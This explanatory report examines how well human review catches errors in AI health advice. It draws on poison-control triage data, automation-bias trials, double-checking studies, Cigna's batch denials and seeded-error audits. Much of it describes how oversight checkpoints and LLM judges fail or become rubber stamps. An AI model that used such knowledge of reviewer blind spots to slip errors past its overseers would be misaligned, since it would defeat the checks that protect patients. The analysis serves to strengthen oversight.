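Reid, Johnson-Arbor and colleagues (2022) analyzed a much larger group of 156,202 cases in *2020 webPOISONCONTROL data summary*. They found 17 major effects and no deaths, and reported that 72.0% of cases had no effect, a minor effect or minimal toxicity. But the outcome was unknown in 46.7% of all cases. When the tool recommends staying home, it automatically labels the case "minimally toxic" and keeps that label unless the user later reports otherwise, so the reassuring outcome for those patients only restates the tool's own advice.

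Another 26.7% of cases were potentially toxic with no known outcome. The tool had told most of these people to call a center or go to a hospital, so they may well have received good care, but its data can't show whether they did.

The pilot's follow-up rate was almost the same as that of telephone centers, which also lose track of patients. The data make it unlikely that the tool often sends home people who then suffer serious harm, but they can't show how its error rate compares with a specialist's. An AI company that offered similar numbers as proof of safety would need to find out what happened to the users who never replied.

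### The tools compared with a poison center

In the 2026 conference poster *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call*, Chary, Reid and Litovitz compared the tool's advice directly with a center's. They took 800 low-risk calls to one center, excluding groups such as deliberate overdoses, pregnant patients and people who had taken several substances. Toxicologists entered each case into webPOISONCONTROL and PoisonHelp, an online tool from America's Poison Centers.

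| Advice | Poison center | webPOISONCONTROL | PoisonHelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 740 | 499 | 138 |
| Call a poison center | 0 | 287 | 662 |
| Go to an emergency department | 60 | 14 | 0 |

The most important cases are the 60 that the poison center sent to an emergency department. webPOISONCONTROL recommended the emergency department for five of them, a call to a poison center for 52 and staying home for three. PoisonHelp recommended a call for 59 and staying home for one.

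The center judged that about 19% of the cases webPOISONCONTROL escalated needed a hospital, compared with 0.6% of those it sent home. PoisonHelp escalated more than twice as many cases, but about the same share of its home cases (0.7%) needed a hospital. The extra calls added little or no measurable safety in this sample. PoisonHelp probably escalates so much because it doesn't collect the amount swallowed or the patient's weight. Without those facts, it can't distinguish a lick of syrup from a full bottle, so it has to refer both to a person.

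Three cases in a sample of 60 give only a rough estimate. The true share that webPOISONCONTROL would keep home could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Chary and colleagues judged that the center had been too cautious in two of the three cases and that the third was a non-urgent psychiatric evaluation. They may be right, but they have ties to the center that owns the tool, so a panel of outside toxicologists would have been more convincing.

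The test also had experts enter the facts, and the father with the bottle would make more mistakes. The center's advice is not a fully independent standard either. Many telephone centers use webPOISONCONTROL's own limits to help decide who needs a hospital, according to ACEP Now's *webPOISONCONTROL is an automated online toxicology tool for patients*. If this center does so, some of the agreement comes from using the same limits.

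An instruction to call a poison center works only if the user calls. Litovitz and colleagues didn't know what eventually happened to the pilot users who got that advice. The tool uses the user's location to make the case available to the right center, so a specialist doesn't have to start from scratch. An AI service could go further and connect the call itself.

### Chatbots and poisoning questions

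A general chatbot accepts the questions that webPOISONCONTROL refuses, but there is much less evidence about how well it answers them. In *Assessing the Performance of ChatGPT in Medical Toxicology Through Simulated Case Scenarios*, Altundağ, Korkut and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT-4o ten cases written by a toxicologist. It scored 90.88% on average and passed nine of them. Its average rose to 97.22% on a second test.

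That model is now badly out of date, and current ones would probably do better. But the test covered managing poisoned patients in an emergency department. A high score shows knowledge of toxicology but is little evidence that a model would ask the father how full the bottle was or find out about the fever medicine. Ten cases are also far too few to reveal a rare but fatal mistake.

Rutgers Health describes a 32-year-old pregnant woman who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. It told her to call the poison line, where specialists assessed the drug and the stage of her pregnancy. The advice was good, but this is a single case, reported by the institution that runs the poison center. webPOISONCONTROL would also have sent her to a specialist, because its rules exclude every pregnant user. Unless a chatbot's developer adds a similar rule, someone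 has to measure how often the chatbot refers pregnant women to the poison line, including those who describe the mistake differently or don't mention that they are pregnant.

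## Estimating how much harm a checkpoint will prevent

webPOISONCONTROL's designers decided in advance which cases needed a person. Designers of other services face the same decision, usually with less data. A short calculation can show whether a check is likely to prevent more harm than it causes, and which of the unknown numbers is most worth measuring.

### The calculation

A check helps when the reviewer corrects a harmful error. It can do harm when the reviewer changes sound advice for the worse, when the patient has to wait, and when the reviewer's time would have done more good elsewhere. The net benefit per case is therefore:

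*B* = (*p* × *d* × *h*) − ((1 − *p*) × *f* × *g*) − *w* − (*t* × *v*)

The values in the table are hypothetical and are all in minutes of a nurse's time. A harm of 2,000 minutes is one that a health service would give up about 33 hours of ordinary nursing to prevent. Money or years of healthy life would work equally well, as long as every term uses the same unit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
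| *B* | Net benefit of the check, per case | 3 minutes |
| *p* | Share of cases in which the AI's advice contains a harmful error | 1% |
| *d* | Detection rate | 35% |
| *h* | Average harm avoided when the reviewer corrects an error | 2,000 minutes |
| *f* | Share of sound cases in which the reviewer wrongly changes the advice | 0.5% |
| *g* | Average harm from one of those changes | 300 minutes |
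| *w* | Average harm from delay, per case | 0.5 minutes |
| *t* | Reviewer's time per case | 2 minutes |
| *v* | Value elsewhere of each minute of the reviewer's time | 1 minute |

In this example, the check prevents 7 minutes of harm per case and causes about 4, so it is worth having. If the detection rate were 15% instead of 35%, the check would prevent only 3 minutes and leave patients worse off overall.

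The harm avoided, *h*, is an average that includes errors the patient would have ignored and errors that somebody else would have caught. If a pharmacist would stop a dangerous renewal the next day anyway, a doctor's earlier check prevents less harm than you would expect from the danger of the drug.

Designers often leave the harm from wrongly changed advice out of their estimates. They should include it, because re-checks on England's NHS 111 line left more very sick patients waiting. Sound cases usually far outnumber harmful errors, so even a small rate of bad changes adds up. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 messages, 100 of which contain harmful errors. If the reviewer catches 35 of the errors and spoils 1% of the 9,900 sound messages, the result is 99 bad changes. If each bad change does more than about a third as much harm as a caught error would have done, the check does more harm than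 good, even before counting delay and the reviewer's time.

The harm from delay varies more between types of advice than any other term does, so designers should do the calculation separately for each type.

### Working backward to a break-even point

Nobody can say exactly how many minutes of nursing a preventable death is worth, but designers can avoid much of this difficulty by calculating how harmful the average caught error must be for the check to break even. In the example, the check's burdens are equivalent to about 4 minutes of nursing per case, and the reviewer catches an error in 0.35% of cases. The check therefore breaks even if the average caught error would have done as much harm as losing 19 hours of nursing. Most people would give up that much nursing time to prevent a missed blood clot, but not to correct a muddled explanation of cholesterol.

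*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to office work done with AI. In its model, a worker checking a draft takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Fixing the error takes ten minutes, and missing it takes up 600 minutes later. Under those assumptions, checking is worthwhile only if at least about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

A company would have to prove that its AI had reached that level before dropping the check. Lijo calculates that proving this with 95% confidence would take 352 audited drafts in a row without an error. The loss from a missed medical error can be far more than 600 minutes. If it were 10,000 minutes, the threshold would fall to about 0.05%, and the company would need about 6,000 error-free drafts in a row.

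### Why two checks rarely multiply

Multiplying the AI's error rate by the reviewer's shows how often harmful advice will get past a human check only if the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than at any other time. People who defend human checks often multiply the two rates without establishing this. If the AI gives harmful advice in 1% of cases and a nurse gets 10% of cases wrong, they conclude that only 0.1% of cases will go wrong after her review.

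A hypothetical example shows how far off the answer can be. Among 10,000 messages, an AI makes 100 harmful errors:

- If the nurse's mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's, she gets 10% of those 100 cases wrong, and 10 errors reach patients.
- If the AI tends to fail on messages that are hard for anyone, she might get 20 of the 100 wrong even without seeing its answers.
- If she also reads the AI's answer first and goes along with it in a quarter of the 80 cases she would have judged correctly, another 20 errors get through, for a total of 40.

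The nurse is equally skilled in all three versions, but four times as many errors reach patients in the last as in the first.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The researchers ran each version through a million tests, and versions failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict, probably because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, in breast screening, cancers that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI.

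Seeing the other party's answer can increase the overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which wrong AI recommendations cut physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, although the physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI. Clinicians' answers can also influence the AI. In 58 cases from another trial, the AI gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. So a company can't get an independent second opinion by having its AI comment on what the doctor has just written.

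Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital, before adopting an AI tool, count the cases that both the tool and the hospital's clinicians get wrong. Clinicians would record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In their made-up example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

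This test is sensible but needs a lot of cases. Under the suggested pass mark, a clinician and an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few clinics could assemble 20,000 cases with agreed right answers. Having the reviewer commit to a judgment first is much easier, and it protects her independence even if nobody measures the overlap. It also takes longer than reading a finished answer, so it raises *t* as well as *d*.

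### What a second nurse adds

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, particularly for children's medicines and high-risk drugs. Two nurses confirm the drug, the dose and the patient before one of them gives the medicine. In an independent double check, each nurse does this without help from the other. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by saying "This is 5 mg of morphine. Can you check it?" A reviewer who reads an AI's answer before the patient's message is doing a primed check.

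The best test so far is *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The researchers hid errors among the medicines, creating 640 chances to catch one. Nurses working alone caught 66.3%, and independent double checks caught 77.7%. Two nurses would have caught about 89% if the second nurse's misses had been unrelated to the first's, so the second nurse added about half the gain expected under that assumption. Double checking took roughly five extra minutes for each set of medicines.

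All of the gain from double checks came from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in double checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. These less experienced nurses caught noticeably more errors alone than as the first checker in a pair, which suggests that they relied on their partners. Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for putting in less effort when someone else shares the task. A nurse who knows an AI has already checked for drug interactions may also check less carefully.

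These nurses were following instructions in a simulation, but on real wards independent checks are rare. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes her team's observations of more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses did one in only 1% of those cases. In 93% of them, the nurses shared information during the check. The team found no link between double-checking and fewer errors.

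*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, helps to explain this. Nurses were required to provide two signatures, so they found a quick way to do it. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The habit survives because that is usually true. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found other common reasons, including interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse nearby.

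Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double-checking. She points to an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring it for high-risk drugs. Errors and deaths did not increase over a 40-month study of 4,417 children. That is encouraging, but the unit counted only errors that staff reported, and pharmacies' records show how many errors go unreported. Deaths from medication errors are also too rare for a study of one unit to detect a small change.

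ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* disagrees, arguing that these checks are worth the effort if hospitals use them selectively and do them properly. The two positions overlap, since Westbrook would still let nurses ask for a second check when they think they need one. At the hospital her team observed, errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it. The nurses may have chosen easier cases, so this doesn't prove that voluntary checks work better. Better evidence may come from England, where NIHR (2025), the public funder of health research, is supporting a five-year program that includes a trial of whether hospitals can safely do fewer double checks.

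### Rare errors are easier to miss

The error rate and the detection rate are separate numbers in the calculation, but a lower error rate can reduce the detection rate. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how often radiologists missed cancers in a working breast screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these added, about 1% of cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the normal workload.

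The radiologists knew that the second session was a test, so the low rate of cancer may not explain the whole difference. But one would normally expect people to try harder with real patients, which makes the result more worrying. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an even larger effect in a simulated baggage search, where reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect in a medical image task, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

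Adding reviewers doesn't always help, because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss a case. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of them. A majority vote among seven students had an even higher miss rate, because most of them were usually wrong about the same images.

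All of this research involves pictures, and reading a patient's message is a different task. But the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality expects a similar problem with AI, because clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs and so miss the few errors it does make. If a new version of an AI makes half as many harmful errors and its reviewers relax, the benefit of the check will fall by more than half, while the cost of the reviewers' time stays the same.

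In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, not people, so the exact numbers shouldn't guide staffing. Still, a company that tells its nurses the AI is "99% accurate" is probably encouraging them to underestimate errors, which is the mistake that loses more time.

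Seeded errors can counteract the effect as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. The students missed fewer Ts when the researchers mixed in extra ones and told them afterward where each one was, but the benefit was largely limited to targets like the added ones. So if a service seeds only wrong doses, its reviewers may get better at spotting wrong doses but not at noticing that nobody asked about diabetes. Seeding cases also isn't necessarily better than using a second reader, since it didn't improve detection over double screening in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

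### Ten thousand messages, reviewed two ways

Another way to make errors less rare among the cases reviewers see is to send them only the cases most likely to contain errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI service answers 10,000 messages, and 100 of the answers contain harmful errors. The service can have nurses spend two minutes on every answer or ten minutes on each of 1,000 selected answers.

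| | Review everything | Review a selected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Time per answer | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Harmful errors among them | 100 | 80 |
| Detection rate | 35% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 35 | 64 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 65 | 16 |
| Errors nobody reviews | 0 | 20 |
| Total reviewing time | 333 hours | 167 hours |
| Time per error caught | 9.5 hours | 2.6 hours |

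Nurses catch nearly twice as many errors in half the time when they review only selected answers. They have longer to think about each answer, and 8% of the answers they see contain a harmful error, instead of 1%.

The 35% for a quick review is, if anything, too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The 80% for a longer review is also optimistic, since nurses working alone in the medication trial caught 66%. At that rate, selection would catch 53 errors and still be well ahead.

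The weakest assumption is that the selected answers contain 80 errors. Reviewing every answer catches 35 errors. A nurse who detects 80% of errors must see at least 44 to catch that many, so selection catches more errors only if the selected tenth contains more than about 44% of them. A random tenth would contain about 10 errors, and the nurses would catch eight. Because selection takes half as many hours, it catches more errors per hour than reviewing everything as long as the selected answers contain more than about 22% of the errors.

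A service can't assume that its way of selecting cases for review is good enough. In the psychiatric triage test, for example, selecting cases by low confidence caught none of the undertriaged emergencies. Rules based on the drug, the symptom or the patient's age may do better, but someone has to test them on cases with known errors.

Even when selection works as planned, nobody checks the other 9,000 answers, which contain 20 errors. These may be the most harmful errors. An answer about crushing chest pain is easy to select, but selection can miss an answer about "a bit of a stomach bug" when the person has ketoacidosis. If the nurses detect every kind of error equally well, reviewing everything would catch 28 of the 80 conspicuous errors and 7 of the 20 hidden ones. That would prevent more harm than selection if the hidden errors were, on average, more than about five times as harmful as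 the conspicuous ones.

The service could use some of the hours it saves to review a random sample of the unselected answers. A sample of 450 would take 75 hours to review at ten minutes per answer, and would contain one harmful error on average. This review would catch few errors, but it would help the service learn what its selection rules miss if it continued for long enough. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits, supports combining selective review with some review of other cases. When the simulated AI became worse at flagging errors, the results of a system that reviewed only flagged cases worsened more than those of a system that also kept some ordinary review.

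### Are there enough reviewers?

Late in 2025, ChatGPT received more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", areas more than a 30-minute drive from a hospital, according to Healthcare Dive. That count excludes messages from the rest of the country, where most Americans live. Reviewing each of the 580,000 messages for two minutes would take about 19,000 hours a week, or 480 people working full time. Over a year, the reviews would take more than two and a half times as long as US poison centers would spend on the first call about every exposure they handle, at 10.8 minutes a call.

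KFF found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, which is about 78 million people nationwide. If each asked one question a week, reviewing every answer for two minutes would take 2.6 million hours a week, the work of about 65,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewing a tenth of the answers for ten minutes each would take about 33,000 reviewers. The actual number of questions could be much higher or lower, and real services would need more staff to cover nights, holidays and sick leave.

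The United States has roughly three million registered nurses, so 65,000 is about one in 50. The country could find that many, but the more nurses the service recruited, the more valuable the work they would be leaving. The first hundred might be semi-retired nurses who like working from home, but the last ten thousand would have to leave wards and clinics that are short of staff. At the Danish triage nurses' pace of just under five minutes a call, 2.6 million hours is enough for more than 31 million calls a week, compared with about 20 million a year to England's NHS 111 line.

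## Telling a working review from a rubber stamp

Even a service with enough reviewers can have a *rubber stamp*, a checkpoint that approves harmful errors at nearly the same rate as sound advice. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI output before anyone uses it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Researchers have tested how well clinicians catch errors by planting mistakes in AI output and counting how many get through.

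### Clinicians shown wrong advice

In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area edited and "sent" 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious mistakes. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the physicians missed each mistake, and only one corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

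Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed the mistake, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without fixing it. Afterward, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

The simulation didn't compare these physicians with others who wrote their replies from scratch, so it can't show how many of the mistakes they would have made anyway. A randomized trial in Pakistan, cited by Amoei and colleagues, does have a comparison group. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the recommendations unaltered. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the first group.

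Those averages probably understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians' scores fell about twice as far on the flawed cases as the averages show. Also, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the errors.

Experiments published in 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 short cases. The recommendation was wrong in 11 of them, and participants found out after each case whether the AI had been right, so they had good reason to be suspicious. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations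 (374 of 748), and they rejected 112 of 680 sound ones.

The participants came from a paid online panel that didn't verify their licenses, and most were nurses judging diagnoses, which isn't their usual job. They gave the wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than the sound ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. This finding still matters for any service that surveys its reviewers, because a reviewer who says she is skeptical of the AI may still approve its mistakes.

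Some reviewers who appear to defer to the AI would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 consultations with software that simulated the patient. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who couldn't see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because the cases were hard enough to mislead both doctors and the AI. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance.

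Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

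### Pharmacists checking tablets with AI

Pharmacists did much better in a trial where everything they needed was on the screen. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to compare a photo of the tablets in a bottle with a reference photo of the right drug. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. Half the pharmacists saw only whether the AI classed the tablets as matching on features such as color and shape. The others also saw a chart of its certainty.

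| The bottle and the AI's advice | Correct without AI | Correct with match display | Correct with certainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The column without AI repeats its figures because those pharmacists had no advice to follow.

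Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists from advice to accept a wrong drug, but the evidence for this is very thin. Each pharmacist received such advice on only two bottles, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions. The percentages work out to 25 correct decisions with the uncertainty chart and 23 without it. The results for false alarms are firmer because they come from 240 decisions per group.

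Overall, pharmacists made more correct decisions with either display than they did alone, even though the researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% to produce enough errors to study. The pharmacists could reject bad advice by looking at the tablets, whereas a physician who reads a plausible reply about a stomach bug has to think of ketoacidosis herself. But nearly a quarter of the bottles in the trial held the wrong drug, and pharmacists might miss more mistakes in a real pharmacy, where wrong drugs are rare.

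### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The clearest case of reviewers signing off without reading concerned insurance payments, not medical advice. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used software to compare the diagnosis on claims for certain tests and procedures with a list of what it would pay for. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

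One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At three minutes each, the reviews would have taken more than four times as many hours as there are in two months, counting nights and weekends. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared these cases.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so a low number of complaints couldn't show that the denials were sound.

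Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. The Hospitalist reports that two members later sued, alleging that Cigna had failed to review claims fairly.

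An AI prescribing service could build the same process with approval as the default. If doctors can approve 50 renewals with one click but have to open a file and write a reason to refuse one, most will refuse very few.

### Is human review mostly symbolic?

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, argue that human review of medical AI reassures people more than it protects them, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the software. They also argue that AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and that review by a supposedly neutral individual misses harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

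The last problem calls for retrospective review, because more careful reading won't solve it. If an AI undertriages older immigrant women slightly more often than other patients, each answer may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern will appear only when someone compares hundreds of cases by group.

The claim about clinicians' constraints fits Cigna and the physicians who edited patient messages, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes. The doctor who signs a dictated note has a great advantage because she knows what she meant to say.

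Other encouraging results are weaker evidence that human review works than they seem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which clinicians using language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. This shows that AI can improve a clinician's answers, but it doesn't show whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final answer. They corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When they first disagreed with the AI, they were right 95.9% of the time if they then accepted its answer, but only 31.7% of the time if they rejected it. A clinician who accepted every AI answer would have scored very well in this study without catching any of the AI's errors.

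Review can even make a strong AI's answers worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model's help and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians, so those who could consult it must have ignored or failed to get much of what it could offer.

The viewpoint is therefore right that requiring a human check guarantees very little. Such checks can still work, though, and they work best when the reviewer can compare the AI's output with something she knows or can see for herself.

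### Two services with 99.8% agreement

Companies like to report how often their reviewers agree with the AI, and these rates are part of the case for Utah's prescribing pilots. But the same rate can come from an excellent AI or an inattentive reviewer. For example, suppose two services each answer 10,000 patients, and their reviewers never change a sound answer.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
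| Harmful errors by the AI | 20 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 10% |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Errors that reach patients | 0 | 180 |

The agreement rate depends on the share of answers the reviewer changes, which is the AI's error rate multiplied by her detection rate, plus any sound answers she changes. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show how often the AI is wrong or how many of its errors she catches. If the rate rises, the AI may be making fewer errors, or the reviewer may be bored and missing more of them.

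### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Seeded errors solve this problem because the service knows how many there are. A simple version would work like this:

1. Clinicians take old, anonymized cases and agree on the right answer to each.
2. They write a version of the AI's answer with one harmful mistake and another version without it.
3. The service slips these cases into the normal queue. Reviewers know that the queue contains test cases but can't tell which ones they are.
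4. The software blocks every test answer from reaching a real patient, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. The service counts how many harmful versions the reviewers stop and how many sound versions they approve.

The sound versions matter because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gives credit only when a checker judges both versions of a case correctly. It tested language models as checkers and found that some leaned toward reporting errors and others toward finding none, sometimes depending on the language. Human reviewers can have similar habits. Unlike models, they may remember a case, so each reviewer should see the two versions months apart or see only one.

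A reviewer can catch most mistakes overall and still miss every mistake of one kind. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. One automated grader caught 91% of the faults overall but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a necessary lab check. A service should therefore report detection rates separately for each kind of mistake, such as wrong doses, missed emergencies and questions never asked.

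Omissions are especially hard to plant in test cases. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. If a test case is supposed to hide a patient's diabetes but still lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, that clue makes the problem easier for a reviewer to spot than intended.

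Small tests give only a very rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. Reviewing 200 test cases at two minutes each takes under seven hours, which a large service can easily spare. Writing convincing cases takes more work, and a small clinic may need to share them with others.

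Testing should also continue after the first few weeks, because reviewers may check less carefully the longer the AI has been right. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had just seen ten correct ones, and a reviewer who has worked with a reliable AI for a year has seen thousands.

### What routine records can add

Seeded errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. A *blind second review* can find others. A second clinician sees the original case without the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision, and writes down her own advice. A third settles any important disagreement, since two good clinicians can reasonably differ.

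The second reviewer has to judge a lot of cases. If a service lets through 65 harmful errors in every 10,000 answers, a random sample of 300 answers contains about two. The reviewer will find more errors for the same effort by choosing more cases from high-risk groups, such as patients with chest pain or those taking blood thinners.

*Time per case* is easy to measure because the software can log it. It can show that a review was inadequate, as it did at Cigna, but not that a review was good. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a reviewer can't properly read a 400-word conversation in ten seconds. Services should look at the whole spread of times, not just the average, because a nurse who spends 15 seconds on each of nine cases and 18 minutes on the tenth still averages about two minutes.

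A slow reviewer may still be following the AI. In the trial by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists took longest with the match display, yet they rejected more of the correctly filled bottles on the AI's bad advice with that display than with the certainty chart.

*Edit rate by error severity* is the share of trivial, moderate and dangerous errors that reviewers correct, counted separately. A plain edit rate is much less useful because it includes edits that don't fix the error, as when the physicians reworked a message but left the mistake in it. In an earlier study, Mass General Brigham found that 58% of GPT-4's drafts to patients needed no editing, while 7% would have been unsafe if sent unedited. A physician who edited 7% of such drafts might have caught every unsafe one or only corrected the greetings in safe ones.

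Someone has to grade the errors to calculate these rates. In a pilot of an AI note-taking tool, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of 7,545 notes and scored each error's potential harm from 0 to 5. Graders need written criteria. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two AI models grading the importance of clinical details agreed barely more often than chance, while models that used a written guide agreed much more often.

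Results by hour of shift show whether tired reviewers miss more. Triage staff in Denmark and England made more mistakes at night, but their night callers may also have been harder to judge. A service can avoid this problem by planting errors in similar test cases and assigning them at random to different hours. Even 200 test cases leave only 25 for each hour of an eight-hour shift, so most services should compare the first half of the shift with the second.

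### Having reviewers judge first

Several changes may help reviewers catch more errors, but each has drawbacks. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's should keep the AI from influencing it, but the evidence is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with opposite results. Physicians diagnosed more accurately when they made a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, while veterinary radiologists did worse that way because they rarely changed their minds.

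The two results may be compatible. When an AI is usually right and the aim is the best possible diagnosis, a clinician who sticks to her own view rejects good advice. That habit is more useful at a checkpoint, where the aim is to catch the AI's errors, though it would still cause some needless changes to sound advice.

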